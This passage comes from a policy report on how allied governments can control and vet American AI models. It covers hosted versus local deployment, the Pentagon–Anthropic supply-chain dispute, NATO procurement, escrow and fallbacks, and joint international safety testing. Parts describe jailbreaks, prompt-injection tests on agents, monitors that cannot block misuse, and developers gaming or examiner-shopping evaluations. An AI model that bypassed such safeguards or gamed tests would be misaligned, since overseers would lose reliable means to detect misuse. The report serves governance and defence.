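| Who can switch it off? | The developer, immediately; the home government, by ordering the developer to | The ally | The ally, immediately; the developer, by refusing to renew |
| Who can change the safeguards? | The developer | The ally, which could also remove them | The developer supplies changes; the ally installs them |
| Who can read the records? | The developer, and the ally as far as the contract allows | The ally | The ally, which sends the developer an agreed part |
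| Who could use it against the stated terms? | The ally's staff or a thief, until the monitor or a reviewer notices | The ally, probably without the developer knowing | The ally, at least until the licence runs out |

The length of the licence determines how much control each side has. Suppose it lasts 90 days and the ally renews it every 30. If the developer stops renewing it, the ally can keep using the model for another 60 to 90 days, which may be long enough to find a replacement. But an agency using the model to spy on journalists would have the same 60 to 90 days. A ten-day licence would stop the spying sooner, but it would also give an honest agency less time to find a replacement.

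Each form can fail without anyone breaking the contract. With hosted deployment, Washington might send the developer a letter like the one in June while the security officer in Warsaw is tracing an intruder through a ministry's network. The developer would turn off the model for foreign users, and the officer would have to continue without it.

With local deployment, the developer might discover a new jailbreak in March and send the ally a better filter the same week, but the ally's testers might not approve it until June. In May, a thief with a stolen login could use the jailbreak, which by then would work only on the ally's copy.

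With the mixed form, the licence might expire over a public holiday because the disk with the new one is still in an embassy's post room. The agency would then lose the use of its model even though both governments wanted it to keep working. Websites sometimes go down for a similar reason, when their owners forget to renew a security certificate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

These problems are most serious for military users, who may depend on a model in combat and often run it on networks the developer can't see. Anthropic's dispute with its own government is the best evidence on whether a developer can hold such users to its terms.

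US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used a special version called Claude Gov. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department accepted those limits for well over a year, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the only language model available for classified work until early 2026, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

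In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

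On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labeled a supply-chain risk. He might also use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide the model without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government cannot do without it.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo had justified it, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

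### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. She also found that it had denied the company a fair hearing and exceeded its powers under the first law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found that it had no authority to make defence contractors cut off Anthropic in work unrelated to the military.

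The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

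Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, though other federal agencies may still use it. A British defence company with a Pentagon contract would presumably also have to keep Claude out of that work, even if the British Ministry of Defence was happy with it.

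On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could still end with the same result.

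Anthropic could refuse a term it disliked, but it lost the Pentagon's business and had to go to court to limit the damage. A smaller developer might have accepted the term. In April the appeals court denied Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

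### Could the developer see a breach?

The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon ever broke the two limits, but Anthropic had little ability to find out. Once it gave the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't stop anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit.

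Anthropic could learn about a particular use of Claude only if somebody told it. Michael complained that one of its executives had questioned a software supplier about Claude's role in a military operation. Judge Lin found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's reliability. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but the appeals court still cited a dispute over that operation as a reason for the Pentagon to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Staff at an AI supplier may reasonably conclude that asking how their system is used is risky.

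The two courts seem to disagree about how much control Anthropic had. Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy by technical means. The appeals court's majority thought Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system might "fail to engage" as a result.

Much of the disagreement is about when Anthropic can change the system. It can't change a copy it has delivered, but it can train the next one to refuse more requests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and the appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model and on updates it could in theory supply. According to Judge Lin's evidence, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model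 before approving it, so they could keep the old one if the new one refused too much.

Training is also a clumsy way to restrict what a model is used for. If an analyst asks a model to list everyone who met a certain man, the request may look the same whether he is a foreign bomb-maker or an American journalist. Refusing all such requests would obstruct legitimate work, but answering them would help with surveillance of journalists. A contract can distinguish between the two purposes, but enforcing it requires someone to know which one the analyst had.

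Testing might reassure the customer, though the government's lawyers doubted it. They told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeal judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But this objection applies to every supplier's model, and the government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than others. An allied ministry with fewer experts than the Pentagon should take the difficulty of evaluating models seriously whichever company it buys from.

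### What other companies accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In February he told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the day Anthropic was cut off. OpenAI said at the time that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that OpenAI would run them in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. It also said the deal ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, largely by relying on existing law and Pentagon policy.

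Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company had lost, and outsiders can't easily check who was right. OpenAI's approach could be better at detecting misuse, because cleared staff may see things that Anthropic could not. But if a limit depends on the law, the government can loosen it by changing the law or interpreting it more generously. Anthropic wanted its two limits to hold even then.

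### What an allied ministry would ask for

An allied defence ministry would probably want permission for every use that its own law allows. Its argument would be even stronger than the Pentagon's, because its supplier is foreign. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical systems creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An article in Tech Policy Press calls private limits on public institutions "reverse regulation" and warns against them when they concern basic questions of privacy and national security. A Polish minister could add that Polish voters have no say over a company in San Francisco or the officials who regulate it.

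The ministry would also want to know in advance what the model will refuse. Michael claimed that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time to ask, but few commanders would accept having to call the company during a missile attack. The ministry might also want a promise that the supplier won't withdraw permission later. Another article in Tech Policy Press describes US rules under which a company can't withdraw permission after deployment, even if someone is misusing the system.

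The developer should hesitate over that last demand, since accepting it would mean giving up its only remedy for serious abuse. A more reasonable contract would include a short list of banned uses that the developer couldn't extend later. The ministry would test the model on permitted tasks before accepting it. An inspector with the ally's security clearance would read the monitor's risk scores and a sample of the prompts, then tell the developer only whether the ministry had used the model for anything on the list. The developer would have to rely on the inspector's honesty, but Anthropic had no inspector to rely on.

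Allies would have less power than the Pentagon to punish a developer for refusing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have happened this way in Europe. A European ministry could still cancel a contract, and that threat matters more to a developer that wants other European customers.

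### NATO's rules and the Maven Smart System

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. The strategy commits members to six principles for military AI:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability
- bias mitigation

Governability, the principle most relevant to control, means that users should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Reliability requires testing a system for clearly defined uses throughout its life. An agency that can't test a hosted model after each update would struggle to meet that standard.

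But the principle covers stopping a system that goes wrong. It does not protect against someone outside NATO's chain of command stopping a system that is working properly. The United States, for example, can restrict an American supplier under its own law without asking the other NATO members.

NATO's largest publicly known purchase of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines information from many sources to help commanders with intelligence, planning and targeting. NATO's technology agency completed the purchase in March 2025 for the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. NATO said the purchase was one of its fastest, taking six months from when it set out the requirement.

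The announcement didn't explain who could read the software's logs, who could suspend it or how much notice NATO would get. The contract may settle these questions, but it is not public. A platform like this can also contain models from other companies, as the Pentagon's partner platforms contained Claude. Without similar terms for each model, NATO could keep the platform but lose the model that reads the documents.

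### The F-35

Allied air forces have had this kind of dependence for years. The F-35 fighter relies on files that help it recognise the radars and missiles it may meet. Specialists prepare these files at laboratories in the United States, including one in Florida that works for Britain and Australia. The jet also depends on American software for maintenance and on a shared supply of spare parts.

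In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid to Ukraine, rumours spread in Europe that the United States could disable an ally's F-35s remotely. The American office that runs the programme denied that any "kill switch" existed, and Belgium's defence chief said the jet was not remote-controlled. Nobody has published evidence of such a switch, but the denials don't prove there isn't one, because few customers can inspect all the software.

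The documented limits matter more. An air force without new files could still fly its jets, but they would gradually become worse at recognising new threats, and a shortage of parts would eventually ground them. The United States can also refuse to deliver jets, which doesn't require a remote switch. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and kept the jets built for it.

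A hosted model is more fragile than an F-35 because it can stop working within minutes. A local model is more like the jet, in that it keeps running while its filters and knowledge of current attacks go out of date. Allies worried about a hidden switch should therefore devote at least as much effort to updates as to the switch.

Some customers bargained successfully. In 2006 British ministers threatened to leave the F-35 programme unless Britain could operate and maintain the aircraft independently, and they signed the next agreement after receiving assurances. Israel won the right to add its own electronic systems. Both had something to offer, since Britain was paying a large share of the development costs and Israel had expertise that the Americans valued. An ally that wants better terms for AI should ask before it signs, preferably together with other buyers.

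### Remedies

Notice periods mainly protect the ally. When the Pentagon decided that Claude was an unacceptable risk, it gave its own units 180 days to remove it. An allied ministry could reasonably ask for the same notice. But a developer can't promise to keep serving a customer after the developer's own government forbids it, and in June foreign users got no notice. The promise would protect the ally much more if the US government made it too. To find out whether 180 days is enough, the ministry could turn off the model in an unimportant office and measure how long the staff take to move their work elsewhere.

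Escrow means leaving a copy of the code and weights with a third party, which releases it to the ally if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws. This protects the ally, although a copy in California would be useless if the US government ordered the holder to keep it. A copy in Switzerland would be safer, but sending it there is an export, so the developer might need permission well before any crisis.

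The developer also needs protection from an ally that opens the copy early. Engineers can encrypt it and split the key among the developer, the ally and the Swiss holder, so that any two of the three parts will unlock it. The ally couldn't open the copy alone, and an order to the developer couldn't stop the other two from opening it. Once a year the ally's engineers should rebuild the system from the deposit in a sealed room and check that it runs, because a deposit with a missing settings file may be worthless. The ally would also need enough chips to run the system.

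A simpler option is a local fallback, an older model that the ally keeps on its own computers and switches to if it loses access to the main one. Judge Lin's findings suggest this could work, since Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a Claude model it had delivered. The fallback protects the ally against sudden loss, and the developer risks the theft of only an older model, though a thief could still misuse it. Every few months, the ally should run the fallback for a normal working week and record which tasks fail. It should also test the safeguards then, because attackers will have had longer to find ways round them.

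A second supplier protects the ally if it falls out with one company, or if that company falls out with its own government. The Pentagon could part with Anthropic more easily because it had other suppliers. The ally gains less if the same event could cut off both suppliers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each American supplier has a 5% chance of cutting off the ally in a given year, and that four of those points come from a US order that would affect every American supplier. Adding a second American supplier would reduce the chance of losing access to both only to about 4%. Adding one in another country, with an independent 5% risk, would reduce it to 0.25%.

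The benefit of having a second system disappears if it can't do the work. The ministry should test both systems on the same tasks and attacks every few months, and make sure staff can switch between them in a day. Keeping two systems costs more, and the second may be weaker, but it lets the ministry compare the first supplier's claims with another system's results.

Joint operation is the only one of these remedies that protects both sides well. The developer and the ally would run the system together in the ally's country, with cleared staff from both. They could divide the powers like this:

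- Either side can pause a particular task for up to an hour.
- Both must agree before anyone loosens a safeguard.
- Both can read the safety records, with names and operational details removed for the developer's staff.
- Neither can end the service without the agreed notice.

Britain and the United States shared control of Thor nuclear missiles, which were kept on British bases from the late 1950s. A launch needed one key held by a British officer and another held by an American. Requiring two keys only makes it harder to act, which suits a nuclear weapon better than a model defending a hospital's network. Two governments sharing control of an AI system would have to decide in advance what happens if they can't agree in time.

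Joint operation is expensive, and the US government could still order the American staff home. The partners could test the arrangement with drills. In one, the developer's staff would leave without warning, and the ally's team would have to keep the model and its safeguards running for a month. In another, someone on the ally's side would secretly try a banned use, and the organisers would measure how long the developer's staff took to notice.

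## Whose safety standards apply?

A drill involving a banned use works only if both partners agree on which uses to ban. They can settle a few in a contract, but the developer has already built many smaller decisions into the safety system, including which requests the model refuses, how dangerous a model must be before it gets stronger protection, and how much risk may remain when it goes on sale. An ally that installs the system adopts those decisions, often without seeing them written down.

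### How two developers define biological danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commit the companies to stronger protection as their models become more capable. Both documents set a lower and an upper level for biological and chemical weapons. The table paraphrases the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

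| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Upper level | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without human help | The model significantly helps expert teams to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |

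These definitions sound alike, but a model could meet one company's without meeting the other's, so the two companies could get the same score on the same test and protect the model differently. For example, a model that can teach a biology graduate to grow a known pathogen but can't help spread it probably meets OpenAI's lower definition, which requires only creating the threat. It may not meet Anthropic's, which also requires using it. At the higher level, a model that helped an expert design a new pathogen capable of killing a few thousand people could count as "Critical" at OpenAI and still fall well short of Anthropic's comparison with a pandemic.

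They also differ on how much harm matters. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2026) recommends that a US law use a definition in line with California's, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company's internal framework and a law have different purposes, so the comparison isn't strict. But a country of five million people would regard an attack that killed 500 of them as a national disaster, and it would want to know which definition its supplier had used.

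The security officer in Warsaw cares more about cyber attacks, where the labels are even harder to compare. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, but Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no formal cyber level, so she can't tell from the ratings whether Astra is more dangerous than Mythos.

### Three governments, three kinds of examiner

Governments disagree about whether developers must meet a safety standard. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

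Anthropic's proposed US law uses the same figure for training but would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The EU's rules could therefore cover a small company that trained a very large model, which Anthropic's proposal would exempt.

The EU lets AI companies set much of the safety standard themselves. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice sets its own danger levels, decides how much risk to accept, and explains those decisions to the Commission. Officials can challenge a weak limit, but the AI Act doesn't specify what share of harmful biological requests a filter may miss. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might be of little help to an allied defence ministry.

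AISI's testing is voluntary, as the Mythos 5.1 dispute showed, and it can't block a release.

The American centre, CAISSI, is also supposed to test models by agreement, but it is in poor shape. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute, NIST, is now also acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about this.

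CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence, but critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

The US government may be applying a safety standard that outsiders cannot see. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants new legislation, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may be an overstatement, but the June controls fit the description. Rasser points out that the president's executive order earlier that month had expressly disclaimed any licensing system.

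### Relying on results nobody publishes

When CAISSI publishes nothing about a model, an ally can't tell whether the model passed, failed and was repaired, or was never tested. Publishing only some results could also mislead. If an examiner tested ten models, found serious faults in four and announced only the six good results, everything the ally read would be true, but it would think the examiner had found no bad models.

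UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian institute's proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold details such as biological test questions or working jailbreaks. Such a report would let an allied officer judge whether the test was relevant to her agency without helping an attacker.

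Governments can also show each other results in confidence. The United States and Britain agreed in 2024 to share vital information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. But the agreement doesn't help Poland, and it doesn't cover whether one country's decision should bind the other.

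If an ally cannot read the method or the result, it should treat American approval as very weak evidence. It would do better to ask the developer for the test logs and repeat a sample of the tests itself. It could also read what American states require developers to publish. California, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a state office. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* suggests that Europeans build links with these state offices. It also advises them to talk to Washington about cybersecurity or catastrophic risk instead of "AI safety", a phrase that has become politically contentious there.

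### What the joint tests found

A group of governments has tried running the same tests together. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain coordinates the network, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Poland takes part only through the EU.

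The network has reported on three exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading and general knowledge | 14, in one of the three tests |
| Second, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests, including crime, privacy and jailbreaks | 10 |
| Third, 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents, and two more for cyber tasks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking puzzles | 9, for fraud and leaks |

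*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that in the first exercise the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. Llama first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British one. The three teams compared their code and logs and found they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answers differently. After they fixed these differences, Llama's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

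Their reading-comprehension scores differed more, though this time nobody had made a mistake. The British gave the model basic instructions and scored it at 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The Americans spent longer improving their instructions, told the model to reason step by step, and got 82.7. If a law had required stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 80, this model would have needed them only in the United States.

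*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that for the second exercise, which was about safeguards, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided blunt refusals, so an examiner who looked only for a flat "no" might miscount refusals.

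The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 fraud and leakage tasks, which the institutes gave to two models in nine languages. One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. The institutes also had two other models judge the agents' work, and compared their verdicts with people's. The better judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the worse one on 23 to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

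A good safety score can be misleading. When a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction, the models were more likely to behave safely in Farsi than in English. After looking more closely, Canada's annotators concluded that this was because the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as the models get better at the language.

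AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests on two open-weight models, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's answers more random, cut one model's average score on one set of puzzles by 39%. In one puzzle, four of ten attempts failed because the test's instructions gave the wrong name for a file. Keyword searches found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

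The report itself needs checking because its summary contradicts its analysis. The analysis finds that temperature hurt model E, but the summary names model F. An ally that read only the summary could have adjusted the wrong model.

These exercises are good evidence that institutes can test together and that method matters a great deal. They are much weaker evidence about the safeguards an allied agency would use today, because the models were old or small and most results came from a single run. The American centre isn't listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the third used its code for one set of puzzles.

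### Sharing measurement but keeping separate limits

Many governments could accept a middle position, in which they measure models the same way but each decides how much risk to tolerate. Suppose several institutes agree that a model with safeguards completes 12 of 100 fraud tasks (an invented figure). Poland might allow no more than 10 and ask for a stronger filter, while Britain might allow 15 and accept the model as it is. Neither would have to repeat the test or adopt the other's limit.

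The network's own guidance is close to this position. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points members agree on, such as stating a test's purpose, reporting uncertainty and giving enough detail for others to repeat it. The network followed this in July 2026 with its first guide for outside evaluators, on making tests comparable. The guide recommends ways to measure but doesn't specify what score governments should consider safe enough.

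AISI's Inspect software makes this kind of sharing practical. It is free and open-source, so an ally can run it without needing permission. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. The software logs the model's messages and use of tools, so another institute can mark the same log with its own scorer without running the model again. In the first joint exercise, the institutes used both Inspect and Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, to see how well the two could work together.

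Governments that use the same software can still disagree, because its scores reflect judgements about what matters. In the third exercise, an agent failed if it helped a thief, but it also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. The 46% pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish between harm, excessive caution and incompetence. The annotators also had to decide whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and countries with different privacy laws could reasonably disagree about that.

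So sharing a single percentage isn't enough. If Poland gets the logs, it can count only the failures it cares about. If the logs are too sensitive to share, institutes could exchange separate totals for each kind of failure.

To stop developers from training models to pass the tests, institutes could share the software openly but keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly.

Separate limits may not last if one country dominates the measurement. NIST (2026) announced in February that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Writing on OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that American state and federal rules are laying the groundwork for a "US-led global framework". Every member has interests, but an ally should check whether the agreed tests cover the harms it worries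 about or only those that concern the US government.

### Rasser's review agency

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy organisation, wants Congress to create an independent agency that allies could trust to review frontier models. The agency would have CAISSI as its technical core, review models for 30 days before release, and publish unclassified findings. If somebody reported an urgent danger, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then order a temporary fix. It would have to explain the order in writing within 30 days.

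The remedy would depend on the problem. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and some monitoring, while a dangerous capability with weak safeguards could lead to temporary restrictions. To keep the agency independent, Rasser proposes fixed terms for its leaders, public funding instead of industry fees, and several competing evaluators. He also wants courts to be able to review its orders. Allies could read the agency's reasons and predict its process, which would address much of what they disliked about June.

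He would then offer allies mutual recognition, under which each government accepts the others' test results instead of repeating the tests. He argues that most allied institutes lack the model access, computing power and cleared staff to review frontier models themselves. Developers would also save time. When Scale AI, a company that tests models, became a partner of the American institute, it made a similar offer to let developers test once and share the results with institutes around the world.

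Rasser would have allies recognise each other's security evaluations first, then agree on common test standards, and align export controls much later. That order seems risky. In the first joint exercise, three expert institutes got noticeably different scores on school mathematics until they compared their code. If the other two had accepted Singapore's first result, nobody would have found the problem. Rasser could reply that common standards may take years, and that allies already rely on American models with no published review. As a compromise, allies could recognise one narrow test at a time, once their institutes had shown that they got the same result.

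Recognition might also go mostly one way. Britain could offer the United States useful results, but a country without an experienced institute would mainly be accepting American ones. The United States and the EU have already committed to pursuing mutual recognition in cybersecurity, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. That could give them some practice before they try it with AI models.

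### The Common Criteria precedent

Governments have recognised each other's computer-security tests since the late 1990s, under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. About 30 countries now take part. For a product such as a firewall, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer writes down what the product should protect against, and which version it wants tested.
2. A licensed laboratory, which the manufacturer usually chooses and pays, tests those claims.
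3. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
4. The other members accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

The members that issue certificates also inspect each other's certification bodies from time to time. Some members only accept certificates and don't issue any.

A certificate's value depends on the claims behind it. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received one in 2002 at the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny, but attackers kept finding serious flaws in the software. The certificate may still have been accurate, because its requirements assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile. The test therefore didn't cover computers connected to the internet.

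Members originally recognised each other's certificates up to that fourth level. But testing at the higher levels was slow and expensive, and depended heavily on the laboratory's judgement, so two certificates at the same level might not be equivalent. In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement. They now fully recognise tests against detailed requirements they have written together for a particular type of product. For other products, they recognise certificates only up to the second level.

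This experience suggests that allies should begin with narrow claims about AI. "This filter missed no more than 1% of these requests" would be much easier to recognise than "this model is safe". The experience also supports agreeing on the test first, the reverse of Rasser's order.

AI models change much faster than firewalls. If a review takes 30 days and the developer updates its filter every week, the filter will have changed about four times before the certificate is issued. Under the Common Criteria, a manufacturer can keep its certificate after a minor change if it shows that the change doesn't affect security. For AI, the institutes could rerun an automated test within hours of each filter update and do a full review only for new models. Certificates should also expire after a few months, because attackers will have found new jailbreaks by then.

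It is harder to tell whether a change to an AI system is small, though. Retraining a filter to block one jailbreak may make it miss something else, and the list of changes won't show that, so even a minor update needs a new test.

### The easiest examiner and the only examiner

If each country has its own examiner and must accept the others' approvals, a developer can choose the most lenient examiner. A single shared examiner avoids this problem, but its mistakes affect every country that relies on it. The size of each risk depends on how the countries combine their results.

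Suppose three institutes make their mistakes independently, and each has a 20% chance of passing a model with a dangerous flaw and a 10% chance of rejecting a sound one. These figures are invented.

| Rule | Chance of passing a flawed model | Chance of rejecting a sound model |
|---|---|---|
| One institute decides for everyone | 20% | 10% |
| The developer needs one pass out of three | 49% | 0.1% |
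| The developer needs all three passes | 0.8% | 27% |

The second rule is the worst for safety, especially if the developer can hide its failures and try again elsewhere. The third is the safest, but it would reject more than a quarter of sound models, so the institutes would need a quick way to settle disagreements.

Real institutes don't make independent mistakes. If all three use the same questions and software, they may all miss the same flaw. In that case, the third rule would be little better than the first. The mistaken router setting in AISI's Zero Energy simulation would affect every institute that copied the simulation. Allies should therefore share log formats and some tests, but each should keep a few tests of its own.

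Under a good arrangement, an ally could accept another country's test result for ordinary use and still repeat the test if it found a specific reason for doubt. Developers would register each model before its first test, and every participating institute would learn about every failure. This would remove most of the advantage of seeking out a lenient institute, without requiring a full set of tests in every country.

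### How to tell whether recognition is safe

Allies could run a trial of recognizing each other's approvals before relying on them. A developer would prepare 60 versions of a protected model and secretly weaken the safeguards in 30 of them, for example by turning off a filter in one language. Each institute would test all 60 without seeing the others' results and decide which to approve.

The institutes should compare their decisions as well as their scores, because a five-point difference is harmless if it never changes a decision. If an institute caught all 30 weakened versions, its allies could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 10% of similar flaws. The institutes should also check whether they missed the same versions, because if they did, adding another institute would help less than the table suggests.

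The developer would then update the model, and the institutes would repeat the exercise a few months later. If they still agreed, allies could start recognising that test, for that kind of model, for a limited time. The allies should keep testing perhaps one recognised model in ten themselves. They should also watch where developers apply, because a sudden preference for one institute could mean it is faster or easier to fool.
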